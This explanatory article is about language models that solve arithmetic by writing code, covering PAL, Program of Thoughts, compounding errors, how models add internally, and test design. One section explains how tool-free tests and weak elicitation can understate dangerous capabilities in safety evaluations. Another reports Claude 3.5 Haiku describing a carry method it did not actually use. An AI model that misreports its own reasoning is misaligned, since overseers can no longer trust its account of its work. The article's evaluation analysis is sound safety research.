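# Code execution as a substitute for arithmetic and symbolic reasoning in language models

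## What it means to solve a problem by running code

In code execution, a language model answers a question by writing a program that other software runs. Researchers took up the technique because language models often make mistakes when they write out long or exact calculations in text, whereas an ordinary computer does the same calculations correctly in a fraction of a second. The technique took its present form in 2022, and large AI companies now sell it as a standard feature. It also makes language models harder to test, because a model that gets a calculation wrong in text may be part of a product that gets it right by running code.

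### How a language model produces an answer

A language model generates text one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a common word, part of a rarer one, a punctuation mark or a few digits. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers that developers adjust until the model predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. Developers then usually train the model further on instructions and on people's preferences, as *Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (Plaat, Wong and colleagues, 2024) describes.

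When a text ends in "93 + 39 =", a language model computes probabilities for the next token as it does for any other text, rather than adding the numbers as a pocket calculator would. It produces "132" if training has made that the most likely continuation. A wrong token stays in the text, and later tokens build on it. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* that models of this kind have no mechanism for correcting their own errors. Newer models often do go back and revise their working, but small error rates still add up over a long calculation. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, in which a model that gets each addition right 90% of the time has a 0.9⁵⁰ chance, or about half of one percent, of getting fifty in a row right.

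Models do much better on word problems when they write out their reasoning steps before the answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) named this series of steps a chain of thought in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Each new token depends on the steps already written, so the model makes several easier predictions instead of one hard one. Cobbe and colleagues had earlier measured the effect on GSM8K, their collection of 8,500 school-level word problems. A model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of the problems when it wrote out its steps and 5.2% when they trained it to give only the answer. When Wei and colleagues had models write a row of dots in place of the steps, scores stayed about the same as with no steps, so the benefit seems to come from the content of the steps and not from the extra computation that a longer text brings.

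An interpreter, usually Python's, is a program that runs the code a model has written and returns the output. *ChatGPT plugins*, OpenAI's 2023 announcement of its first tools for ChatGPT, points out that a language model on its own only emits text, and that another process has to act on any instructions in that text. That process belongs to the harness, the software around a model that supplies tools, memory and turn limits. The harness finds the code in the model's output, passes it to the interpreter and handles the result.

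### One problem, solved twice

*PAL* ("program-aided language models"; Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) uses a problem about a bakery. The bakers make 200 loaves, sell 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and then a grocery store returns 6 unsold ones. How many loaves do they have?

A correct chain of thought might run: the bakery sold 93 + 39 = 132 loaves; that left 200 − 132 = 68; six came back, so it has 68 + 6 = 74. A program for the same problem takes five lines:

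```python
baked = 200
sold_morning = 93
sold_afternoon = 39
returned = 6
print(baked - sold_morning - sold_afternoon + returned)
```

The interpreter prints 74. The division of labour looks like this:

| Work | In the chain of thought | In the program |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the four quantities out of the story | Model | Model |
| Seeing that sales come off and returns go on | Model | Model |
| Writing valid Python | Not needed | Model |
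| Computing 200 − 93 − 39 + 6 | Model | Interpreter |
| Keeping track of intermediate results | Model, in text | Interpreter, in memory |

The top three rows of the program column make up formalization, the translation of a problem from ordinary language into code or logic that a machine can run. The interpreter contributes nothing to it. In Gao and colleagues' illustration, for example, the chain of thought for the bakery problem ends in the wrong answer, 62, because it subtracts the six returned loaves instead of adding them. The arithmetic is correct, since 200 − 132 − 6 is 62. A program with the same minus sign in its last line would also have printed 62.

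The interpreter becomes more useful as the calculation grows. If the example had 4,817,203 loaves instead of 200, a model working in text would have to produce every digit of 4,817,077, while the program would change in only one line. If a problem repeats a step fifty times, as when a savings account earns yearly interest, the chain of thought has to work through all fifty steps, while the program needs only a short loop. Code can also help with equations. Chen and colleagues give the example of a cubic equation for an interest rate, which the model gets wrong in text but a standard Python library solves once the model has written it down.

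### Prompting, training and scoring

Developers can get a model to write programs in place of prose by showing it examples or by changing its parameters.

In few-shot prompting, the prompt contains a handful of solved problems followed by a new one, and the model continues the pattern without any change to its parameters. (A prompt with instructions but no examples is "zero-shot".) In Gao and colleagues' notation, an ordinary few-shot prompt is a series of question-answer pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ). Chain-of-thought prompting puts the reasoning tᵢ between them, which gives triples (xᵢ, tᵢ, yᵢ). PAL uses pairs (xᵢ, tᵢ), where tᵢ contains the program, and omits the answers because the interpreter produces the answer. Three to six examples were typically enough.

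Reinforcement learning changes a model's parameters to make the kinds of output that earn high rewards more probable. The model attempts a problem many times, and a scoring rule gives each attempt a reward. In mathematics, the reward often depends only on whether the final answer matches the known one, so nobody has to write out worked solutions for training. An attempt may include calls to an interpreter, so training can affect both when the model writes code and what code it writes.

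Because software picks tokens partly at random, a model can answer a question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. Evaluators therefore report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is plain accuracy. Cobbe and colleagues' "test@N" counts problems in the same way. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, so a model that solves a problem one time in five has a pass@10 of about 89%. A high pass@k is most useful to someone who can recognise a correct answer, for instance by checking whether a piece of software breaks. Otherwise the user must choose among the answers. One way to choose is by majority vote, and the accuracy of that vote, which some papers report as "consensus@k", is often lower than pass@k.

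### Three ways to attach a machine

A developer who wants a machine to do the calculating must decide when it runs and where its output goes. There are three main arrangements.

A calculator can correct the arithmetic in a model's written solution. Cobbe and colleagues added annotations to the solutions on which they trained their models, so that a line about eight dozen cookies contained the string `<<4*2=8>>`. At test time, when the model had written a well-formed annotation as far as the equals sign, the software evaluated the expression in Python and inserted the result in place of the model's next tokens. If the expression raised an error or ran too long, the model continued unaided. This method removes arithmetic slips but not other errors. In one of the paper's sample solutions, about a kennel with three German Shepherds and two bulldogs, the model multiplies one Shepherd's daily 5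 kilograms by seven days, multiplies the number of bulldogs by seven, and adds 35 and 14 to get 49 kilograms of food a week. The arithmetic is right, but the correct answer is 147. Chen and colleagues tried a looser version, in which a calculator repairs the equations in a finished chain of thought. It raised the GSM8K score of Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, from 63.1% to 65.4%, compared with 71.6% when the model wrote whole programs. Chen and colleagues attributed the small gain to the rigid repair step, which misses many of the errors.

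A model can also write one complete program, which the interpreter runs once at the end. PAL and Program of Thoughts both work this way. They are forms of program-aided prompting, in which a model is prompted to write its solution as a program for an interpreter to run. The output normally goes straight to the user as the answer. Program of Thoughts adds a step for one set of multiple-choice questions. In one example, the program could calculate that two trains meet after 2.05 hours, but the options were clock times, so the number went back to the model to be converted to a clock time. Apart from such cases, the model never receives the result, so it can't fix an error such as a misspelled variable name, and the user gets an error message instead of an answer.

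In the remaining arrangement, called tool-integrated reasoning, the model calls the interpreter repeatedly while it reasons. Generation stops at the end of each block of code, the harness runs the block and appends the output to the text, and the model continues from the extended text. If the output is an error message, the model can respond with a corrected line. Gao and colleagues mentioned the possibility of repeated calls in 2022 but used a single run for simplicity. In OpenAI's product of the following year, the session persisted through a conversation, so later code could use earlier results.

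Cobbe and colleagues published their calculator annotations in October 2021, and chain-of-thought prompting followed in early 2022. PAL and Program of Thoughts appeared within days of each other in November 2022. OpenAI released Code Interpreter, which gave ChatGPT a Python interpreter in an isolated environment, as an alpha in March 2023 and to paying subscribers that July, according to Datanami's *OpenAI Releases ChatGPT Code Interpreter, ‘Your Personal Data Analyst’* (2023). In April 2025, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, "reasoning models" that write a long chain of thought before they answer. According to its announcement (OpenAI, 2025), the company used reinforcement learning to teach them how and when to use tools. Their system card (OpenAI, 2025) describes them as using Python and other tools within the chain of thought. OpenAI has since replaced both in ChatGPT with newer models.

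### What a failed test in text can tell an evaluator

With a Python interpreter, o4-mini scored 99.5% (pass@1) on the 2025 AIME, a competition exam for American school students. In the model's announcement, OpenAI warned readers not to compare this result with the scores of models without tools, because a computer makes the exam meaningfully easier. A test with an interpreter measures something different from a tool-free test, in which the model may only produce text. The gain from tools is a system's score with tools minus its score without them on the same tasks. Which score to look at is a matter of taste for a mathematics exam, but the choice matters much more when the test is meant to show that a system is safe.

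AI companies and government institutes test models for capabilities that could do serious harm. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge among them, along with psychological manipulation and the ability to do AI research. Such testing depends on elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or training to bring out a model's best performance. Poor elicitation can hide much of what a model can do. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) cite a test on buffer overflows, a common type of security flaw. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of them. In a new harness, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. The improvement did not come from the model's parameters, but Barnett and Thiergart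 do not say how much any one component contributed, so the result does not measure what an interpreter adds.

Testing for a dangerous capability directly gives a warning only once a model has it. For an earlier warning that such a capability is near, evaluators also use precursor tasks, which test sub-skills, the simpler abilities that a harder task is presumed to require. Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, describe precursory capabilities as smaller components that are indispensable to a larger one. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) describes them more strongly, as "but for" skills without which a given action by a model is impossible.

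If a model can run code, failing a tool-free calculation test does not show that a project requiring such calculations is out of reach. Suppose an evaluator believes a dangerous project requires long, exact calculations, sees the model fail most of them in a tool-free test, and concludes that the project is out of reach for now. This reasoning treats two different abilities as the same skill. The project requires correct results from any source, but the test measures whether the model can produce them in text. A system with an interpreter can deliver the results even if the model inside it still fails the test.

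This doesn't require a sophisticated attacker. Real Python's *OpenAI Code Interpreter*, a guide for programmers, lists the price of a session in OpenAI's hosted environment as three cents at the smallest size, and notes that Anthropic offers an equivalent for its Claude models.

The evaluator may still be right about the project. An interpreter can only run the program the model gives it, so a model that cannot formalize the problem gains nothing from having one. Some sub-skills, such as winning a stranger's trust, have no obvious program. A product may also lack an interpreter, or have one without internet access, as OpenAI's did in 2023. Barnett and Thiergart argue that no evaluation can establish an upper limit on what a model can do, because someone may always find a better method of elicitation. Calculation is an easier case, because the evaluator knows which tool is missing and can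 easily add it and rerun the test. Dangerous tasks are harder to judge when code can replace only some of the required sub-skills.

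## Finding where calculation in text breaks down

A wrong answer in a tool-free test rarely shows by itself what caused the error. The model may have misunderstood the problem, or it may have chosen the right operations but made an arithmetic mistake, either on one hard calculation or somewhere in a long series of easy ones. Researchers distinguish these cases by tracing how models add and multiply internally and by testing them on calculations of controlled length.

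### How small errors add up

Suppose each step of a calculation succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. A calculation of n steps then succeeds with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.9 and n = 50, this gives the half of one percent that Chen and colleagues worked out for fifty additions. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solved the formula for length instead. If H is the number of steps at which the chance of success falls to s, then pᴴ = s, and so

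H = ln s / ln p,

rounded up to a whole step. Setting s to one half gives these lengths:

| Accuracy per step | Steps at which success falls to one half |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,932 |

When p is close to 1, H is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes H about ten times as large. The difference between 99% and 99.9% accuracy would be hard to detect in a test of single additions, but over a calculation of 300 steps it raises the chance of success from 5% to 74%.

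### Where independence fails

The formula assumes that the error rate stays constant and that one error ruins the answer. Neither is quite true of language models.

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, allowed for recovery. Let ε be the chance of an error at each step, and let c be the highest chance that a step taken from a wrong intermediate result lands back on the right one. The probability sₙ of being right after n steps then satisfies

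sₙ ≤ (1 − ε)sₙ₋₁ + c(1 − sₙ₋₁).

As n grows, this upper limit approaches c/(c + ε) instead of falling to zero. Dziri and colleagues expected c to be tiny, because a wrong input seldom leads to the right output. But a reasoning model can check and correct its working, which makes c much larger. If ε and c are both 0.1, the upper limit after fifty steps is about 50%, a hundred times the figure without recovery.

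Errors can also lead to more errors. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary in which each five-letter word stood for a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or recall of facts, so only the execution could fail. When Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, answered without writing out any reasoning, it was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns fewer than half of its runs were still free of mistakes.

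To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with a chosen mixture of right and wrong ones. With an error-free history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy at that turn fell as the history contained more wrong answers, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. This may happen because training rewards a model for continuing a text in the most likely way, and a text full of wrong totals is likely to continue with another one.

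Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. For models without this ability, deleting the earlier turns reduced the problem, while instructions to check the answers only partly solved it. The formula therefore works best as a baseline. If a model does worse than pⁿ, its earlier mistakes may be causing new ones, and if it does better, it is probably correcting them.

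### How a model adds small numbers

The error rate per step depends on how a model does a single sum, starting with how its tokenizer splits numbers into tokens, which varies between models. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports that Llama3.1-8B has a single token for every whole number up to 999, while the older GPT-J has one only up to 361. Gemma-2-9B uses a separate token for each digit.

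Multi-digit tokens make columns hard to line up. If a tokenizer splits numbers into groups of three digits from the left, 4817203 becomes 481, 720 and 3, while 48172 becomes 481 and 72, so the token 481 stands for 4,810,000 in one number and 48,100 in the other. Carrying is also difficult because a model normally writes an answer from left to right, while carries move from right to left. For example, 4998 + 5001 is 9999, but 4999 + 5001 is 10000, so the model has to account for the last digits before it writes the first.

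Current language models are transformers, neural networks that pass each token through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a block of units called neurons, which processes the information at one position. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the parts that do arithmetic in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models. In activation patching, their main method, they ran a model on a prompt such as "226 − 68 =", replaced one component's output with its output for a different arithmetic prompt, and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed.

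In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt, and neurons in the middle and late layers then favour particular answers. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, are enough for most of the model's performance. Many of them follow a crude rule. For example, one is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and makes answers in that range more likely. Each rule makes the right answer slightly more likely, and together they usually make it the most probable token. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". When they switched off the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on the problems it covered fell by an average of 29 points from 95%, more than on other problems. When the model answered wrongly, relevant rules still applied but favoured the right answer a little less strongly.

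Kantamneni and Tegmark tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the models solved 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% respectively. All three represent a number in a shape resembling a helix, which combines a straight line that tracks the number's size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. In the sum 36 + 59, for example, 36 is at position 6 on the circle that repeats every 10, and moving nine places for 59 leads to position 5, the last digit of 95. They argue that the models add by combining such rotations, as if moving the hands of a clock.

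Replacing GPT-J's internal representation of a number with the nearest point on a fitted helix kept about 86% of the original's effect on the answer, compared with 37% for a polynomial curve. However, the experiments failed to isolate the step that combines two helices into a third, and the helix explained less of what the model does in division and multiplication.

The two accounts overlap. A neuron that responds whenever a sum ends in 5 follows a simple rule, and its activity also repeats with period 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that rotation may be one of several methods.

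A larger commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, also combines several partial methods when it adds 36 and 59. One path through the network produces a rough total near 92. A parallel path handles only the last digits and favours answers that end in 5, because the numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they give 95. But when a user asks how it got the answer, the model describes the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the one. An evaluator therefore can't find the source of an arithmetic error just by asking the model how it calculated.

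Most of this evidence concerns numbers that fit into one or two tokens, and Nikankin and colleagues warn that models with single-digit tokens may work differently. Still, a model could not extend any of these mechanisms to longer numbers simply by repeating it. For those numbers, it must either write out intermediate results or have learned an additional method.

### Why multiplication is harder to learn

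Long multiplication requires many more intermediate results than addition. Number the digits of two factors a and b from the right, starting at 0. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, write the k-th digit of the product as

cₖ = (sₖ + rₖ₋₁) mod 10,

where sₖ is the sum of all products aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k, and rₖ₋₁ is the carry from the column to the right. For 12 × 34, the first column gives 2 × 4 = 8. The next gives 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, so the model must write 0 and carry 1. The last gives 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, and the answer is 408. With two four-digit factors, the fourth digit from the right already depends on ten separate products.

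Bai and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on 80,800 four-digit multiplications, with the digits reversed so that carries would move in the order the digits are written. A model trained only on questions and answers got fewer than 1% of new problems right, although about 81% of its individual digits were correct. It learned the digits at both ends of the answer but never the middle four, which depend on the most products of digit pairs. A network with six times as many layers failed in the same way.

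Another model with the original small design reached 100%. Bai and colleagues first trained it on worked solutions, then deleted a few more tokens of the working at each stage until only the question and answer remained. To trace how the model multiplied, they changed one digit of a factor at a time and looked for the running total in its internal state. Its first layer stores products of digit pairs, and its second layer retrieves the products needed for each column. A third model, trained without worked solutions but with an extra training signal that rewarded it for representing the running total, reached 99%. A small transformer can therefore multiply four-digit numbers, but ordinary training on answers tends to get stuck before the model learns the method.

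*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) instead attributes the difficulty to writing numbers in a line, which places digits that must interact far apart. If the products of digit pairs are laid out in a grid, each step involves only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough to multiply. This would explain why Bai and colleagues' model needed help to connect distant digits, but a language model that receives its numbers as a line of text still has the same difficulty.

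Carries also affect accuracy. *Close enough?* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-2B, a small recent model, on products of different sizes. For most sizes, accuracy was highest on problems without carries, lower on those with one or two columns that carry, and lowest on those with more. Two products with the same number of digits can therefore differ a good deal in difficulty.

### How far the failure has receded

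In 2023, Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4, given no examples, solved 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications and almost none of the larger ones. They also trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it had seen but failed on larger ones, even when its training included worked steps. Most errors in the working came from correct operations on values that were already wrong. Models often got the first and last digits of a product right, since these depend mainly on the first and last digits of the factors.

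*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most models now solve more than 90% of three-digit multiplications when they must reply with only the number. Even the leading models still cannot do five-digit multiplication under that rule.

In the algebra tests of *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), leading models stayed above 50% on multiplications of up to eight digits, presumably because they could write out intermediate results. Smaller models collapsed at four digits, and every model failed at fifteen. The models had little trouble adding the same large numbers. The work in addition grows in proportion to the number of digits, but in long multiplication it grows with the square, so two eight-digit factors require 64 one-digit products and two fifteen-digit factors require 225.

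Progress on long series of easy steps has been much greater. Sinha and colleagues also asked models to add up many dictionary entries in a single reply, and looked for the largest number that each could handle with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not get beyond six. The reasoning models did far better:

| Model | Longest series at 80% accuracy | Errors per step that this implies |
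|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,750 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,940 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,720 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

The last column applies the formula pⁿ = 0.8, so it reflects only the errors that a model failed to correct. These models date from 2025, and their successors can probably handle longer sums. The task is also easier than many real calculations, because a model can add the numbers in any order or in groups, rather than needing each result before it can start the next step.

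A fifteen-digit product takes far fewer than 2,000 one-digit operations, so the number of steps alone may not explain why models fail at it. In the dictionary task, the running total typically stays within a few thousand even after 2,176 additions. A long product requires the model to keep many digits in the right columns, which may be harder than updating a short total. Differences in how much reasoning the two tests allowed could also explain part of the gap.

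Symbolic manipulation shows a similar pattern. The models in *Beyond Accuracy* scored close to 100% across twelve levels of operator difficulty, though the weaker ones dipped slightly on exponentials and hard powers. Every model's accuracy collapsed on expressions longer than about 200 tokens. *Beyond Accuracy* attributes this to the expressions' deep nesting and long chains of operations rather than to their length. Every model had difficulty factoring quadratics but handled standard algebraic identities easily. Factoring may be harder because it requires searching for numbers that fit, whereas an identity only requires matching a pattern.

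### Varying one thing at a time

To locate a failure, an evaluator can first make the numbers larger while keeping the reasoning the same, then make the calculation longer while keeping the numbers small. In the bakery problem, for example, the evaluator can raise the number of loaves into the millions. Gao and colleagues enlarged the numbers in a collection of word problems for their GSM-Hard test. To lengthen the calculation, the evaluator can add more two-digit sales and returns.

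| As the numbers grow | As the steps increase | Likely cause | Would an interpreter help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls | Accuracy holds | Single operations on long numbers | Yes, even as a plain calculator |
| Accuracy holds | Accuracy falls | Slips while carrying out a known plan | Yes, if the model can write the plan as a program |
| Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | Both of these | Yes, on the same condition |
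| Low from the start | Low from the start | Reading the problem or choosing the operations | Probably not |

Multiplication tests need extra care because longer factors also add hidden steps. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) measures the work as the total number of digits times the number of non-zero digits, and finds that this product predicts accuracy well. 4,000 × 3,000 has a load of 16 and 4,817 × 3,926 has a load of 64, although the factors are equally long. If a model solves only the easier one, the length of the numbers is not the main obstacle. Asking the model to add the same numbers is another way to check whether length is the problem.

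The evaluator can also use the formula to predict how accuracy should fall as the number of steps increases. If a model gets 90% of ten-step problems right, it should get 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of fifty-step problems right. A much lower score suggests that earlier errors make later ones more likely, which the evaluator can test by correcting the earlier answers and running the later steps again. A sudden drop to zero at a certain length may only mean that the model reached its output limit. The prediction is rough. With 100 test problems, a measured 90% could easily be 87% or 93%, which changes the forecast for fifty steps to 50% or 70%.

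Repeated attempts help distinguish occasional slips from problems a model can hardly solve at all. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) uses 32 attempts at each of 50 problems for every combination of model, operation, number base and digit count. A model that solves a problem one time in ten has only about a 3% chance of failing all 32 independent attempts, so a problem that stays unsolved probably reflects a more lasting weakness. The study also compares base 10 with base 7, where the rules for carrying are the same but the familiar addition and multiplication tables no longer apply. A model that does well only in base 10 is probably relying on those tables more than on a general method.

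Before running any of these tests, the evaluator has to confirm that the model is calculating in text. Bai and colleagues note that some commercial models that multiply long numbers correctly may be using tools.

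## Writing the problem as a program

A model that picks the right operations but makes mistakes carrying them out can write the operations as code instead. PAL and Program of Thoughts, the two program-aided prompting methods from 2022, both do this with a single program that runs once. Both papers also report experiments that change one part of the method at a time, and these are still the best evidence of where the benefit comes from.

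### What goes into the prompt

A PAL prompt opens with a few solved problems. Gao and colleagues took many of them from earlier work on chain-of-thought prompting and rewrote the solutions as code. Suppose one of the problems reads: a hall has 14 rows of 22 seats, and 57 people sit down. How many seats stay free? A solution in PAL's style would be:

```python
# The hall has 14 rows of 22 seats
rows = 14
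seats_per_row = 22
total_seats = rows * seats_per_row
# 57 people sit down
people_seated = 57
answer = total_seats - people_seated
```

The lines that begin with "#" are comments, which Python ignores. They give the reasoning for each step in ordinary language beside its code. The comments did not help further on school mathematics, so Gao and colleagues left them out there and relied on variable names that describe each number.

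The example does not include the result, 251. A model imitates its examples, so if they ended in a number, the model would also write a number after its code, and that number would come from its own arithmetic.

Code also suits some problems with hardly any arithmetic. Asked how many vegetables there are in a list of furniture and food, the model writes down each vegetable with its quantity, leaves out the chairs and fridges, and has Python add up the rest. The model still has to classify the items correctly, for example by counting a cauliflower as a vegetable. For questions about a row of coloured objects, the model puts the objects in a Python list, where `objects[-1]` is always the last one, while in text the last object may be "the fifth" in one question and "the third" in another. Gao and colleagues looked at 20 such questions and found that the model often gave low probabilities to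 numbers, positions and object names in text, but typically gave high probabilities to the equivalent code.

### Equations, comments and clock times

Program of Thoughts adds SymPy, a Python library that solves equations. Suppose savings of 20,000 dollars would grow by 1,000 dollars more in three years with compound interest than with simple interest at the same rate. To find the rate, the model only has to describe the two sums:

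```python
from sympy import symbols, solve
rate = symbols("rate")
sum_compound = 20000 * (1 + rate)**3
sum_simple = 20000 * (1 + 3 * rate)
solutions = solve(sum_compound - sum_simple - 1000, rate)
```

SymPy returns three solutions, roughly 0.126, −0.132 and −2.994. Only the first makes sense as an interest rate, but the equation doesn't encode that restriction, so the program also needs a line that picks the positive solution.

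Chen and colleagues also wrote a zero-shot version. Without examples to follow, the model sometimes put all its reasoning into comments, which left the interpreter with nothing to run. To prevent this, they subtracted 2 from the model's score for "#", the token that starts a comment, before the scores were converted to probabilities. This divides the token's odds by e², or about 7.4, so a 50% chance falls to about 12%. Zero-shot Program of Thoughts then solved 57.0% of GSM8K problems. Chen and colleagues compared this with an earlier result of 40.5% for zero-shot chain of thought with GPT-3. They mainly used Codex in their own tests, so part of the difference may come from the model.

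Program of Thoughts can also send a program's result back to the model for further reasoning in text. The model learns from the examples in the prompt to end its program with the words "keep prompting" when it needs this step. In the problem about the two trains, the program's result is 2.05 hours. The model then works out that this is two hours and three minutes, so trains that leave at 11:00 meet at 13:03. Of the eight datasets that Chen and colleagues used, only AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, needed this step.

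Unlike prose, a program written by a model can delete files when it is run, so Chen and colleagues blocked the model's programs from importing any modules outside a fixed list.

### The first results

Gao and colleagues gave Codex the same examples in both forms, as text and as code. These are the percentages of problems it solved:

| Task | Chain of thought | PAL |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 65.6 | 72.0 |
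| GSM-Hard (the same with larger numbers) | 23.1 | 61.2 |
| Coloured objects in a row | 86.3 | 95.1 |
| Questions about a table of penguins | 79.2 | 93.3 |
| Working out dates | 64.8 | 76.2 |
| Repeating words according to a rule | 68.8 | 90.6 |
| Counting objects of one type | 73.0 | 96.7 |

The paper's text gives slightly different figures for GSM-Hard, 20.1% and 61.5%, but the gap is close to 40 points either way. The word-repetition task has only 32 questions, so its scores correspond to 22 and 29 correct answers.

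On GSM8K, taking a majority vote over 40 sampled answers narrowed PAL's lead over chain of thought from 6.4 points to 2.4 (80.4% against 78.0%). One likely reason is that arithmetic errors vary between attempts, so wrong answers rarely match and the correct one can win the vote.

GSM-Hard shows the largest difference, but the way it was built affects how far that result can be trusted. About half of the numbers in GSM8K are whole numbers from 0 to 8. Gao and colleagues replaced one number in each question with a random number of up to seven digits, so all 1,319 questions needed new answers. For the 71% that PAL had originally solved, they put the larger number into PAL's own program and ran it again. For most of the others, they sampled new programs until one solved the original question, and they worked out the last 50 answers by hand.

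The answer key therefore comes mostly from programs that Codex wrote. If a program had reached the right answer to an original question through faulty reasoning, the key would now contain an error, and PAL might well repeat it. Gao and colleagues checked 25 programs by hand and found no such case. Some of the new questions are also absurd. One describes a bumper-car rink with 9,318,738 red cars and 75 cars in total, and asks how many are yellow. Python handles large numbers as easily as small ones, yet PAL also lost about 11 points on GSM-Hard, so arithmetic errors can't be the only reason scores fell.

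When a model reasons in text, large numbers might lower its score by disrupting its reasoning or only by causing arithmetic errors. To find out which, Gao and colleagues compared chains of thought for 25 questions, each with small and large numbers, and in 16 of them the reasoning was nearly the same. For example, one question asks for the price of a bag after a 5% discount. Codex correctly calculated 95% of $140 as $133. When the price was $3,921,772.0722, it again took 95%, but wrote 3,730,654.0682 instead of about 3,725,683.47.

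The comparison was loose. In one pair counted as a match, about contact lenses, the chain of thought for the large numbers applies a discount that the chain for the small numbers omits. The 25 cases also include some that the model solved in both versions. Still, the check suggests that arithmetic was the main problem, and so does another experiment. When Gao and colleagues put large numbers into the prompt's examples, the chain-of-thought score rose only from 23.3% to 23.8%, so unfamiliarity with such numbers probably didn't cause the low score.

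### Taking the method apart

PAL changes several things at once. The model writes code instead of prose, breaks the solution into named steps and leaves the calculation to an interpreter. Tests on GSM8K with Codex show what happens when some of these parts are missing:

| What the model writes | What calculates the answer | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | Model | 19.7 |
| A program followed by the answer | Model | 23.2 |
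| A program with a single line | Interpreter | 47.8 |
| A program with single letters as names | Interpreter | 59.0 |
| The same with explanatory comments | Interpreter | 69.0 |
| A chain of thought | Model | 65.6 |
| A chain of thought with calculator repairs | Model and calculator | 65.4 |
| A full PAL program | Interpreter | 72.0 |

The calculator result is from Chen and colleagues, and the other results are from Gao and colleagues. Chain of thought without a calculator scored 63.1% in Chen and colleagues' test and in the test of variable names, so differences of two or three points between rows mean little.

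When the model had to write the answer itself after its program, it did barely better than with no reasoning. Gao and colleagues concluded that the main benefit comes from combining the model with the interpreter. But this test is harsh, because a PAL program contains only formulas, and the model must get from them to the final number in one step. A chain of thought would give it intermediate results to build on, such as 132 loaves sold. A fairer test would let the model work through its program step by step in text.

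Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) ran that test in *To CoT or not to CoT?*. They had newer models write a program and then either solve it step by step in text or pass it to Python. On GSM8K, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B scored 94.7% when it solved its own programs in text and 94.4% when Python ran them. On GSM-Hard, which has harder numbers, it scored 49.7% in text and 68.0% with Python. The much smaller Mistral 7B did better with Python on both, rising from 45.0% to 59.8% on GSM8K and from 18.7% to 44.2% on GSM-Hard.

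Variable names affect the model's accuracy, even though they make no difference to how Python runs the program. With single letters in place of descriptive names, the program scored below chain of thought, and adding comments that explained the letters recovered most of the loss. Chen and colleagues found much the same with Program of Thoughts, whose score on GSM8K fell from 71.6% to 60.2% when they replaced the names with letters. It fell to 45.8% when the model had to write the whole solution as one equation. The names and separate steps seem to help the model keep track of what each number refers to, much as the sentences do in a chain of thought. On SVAMP, a set of simpler word problems, the same changes lowered the score by only one to three points.

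Correcting the arithmetic in chain of thought with a calculator closed only about a quarter of the performance gap with programs. This suggests that chain of thought has other weaknesses, but the calculator also missed many errors, so the test doesn't measure exactly how much of the gap is due to arithmetic.

A model must also be able to write code. OpenAI's text-davinci-001, an early model with little skill at programming, solved 26.5% of GSM8K problems with chain of thought and only 8.6% with PAL. Text-davinci-002 scored 46.9% and 65.8%, and text-davinci-003 65.3% and 69.8%. Code gave an advantage once the models could program, but the advantage shrank as they improved at reasoning in text.

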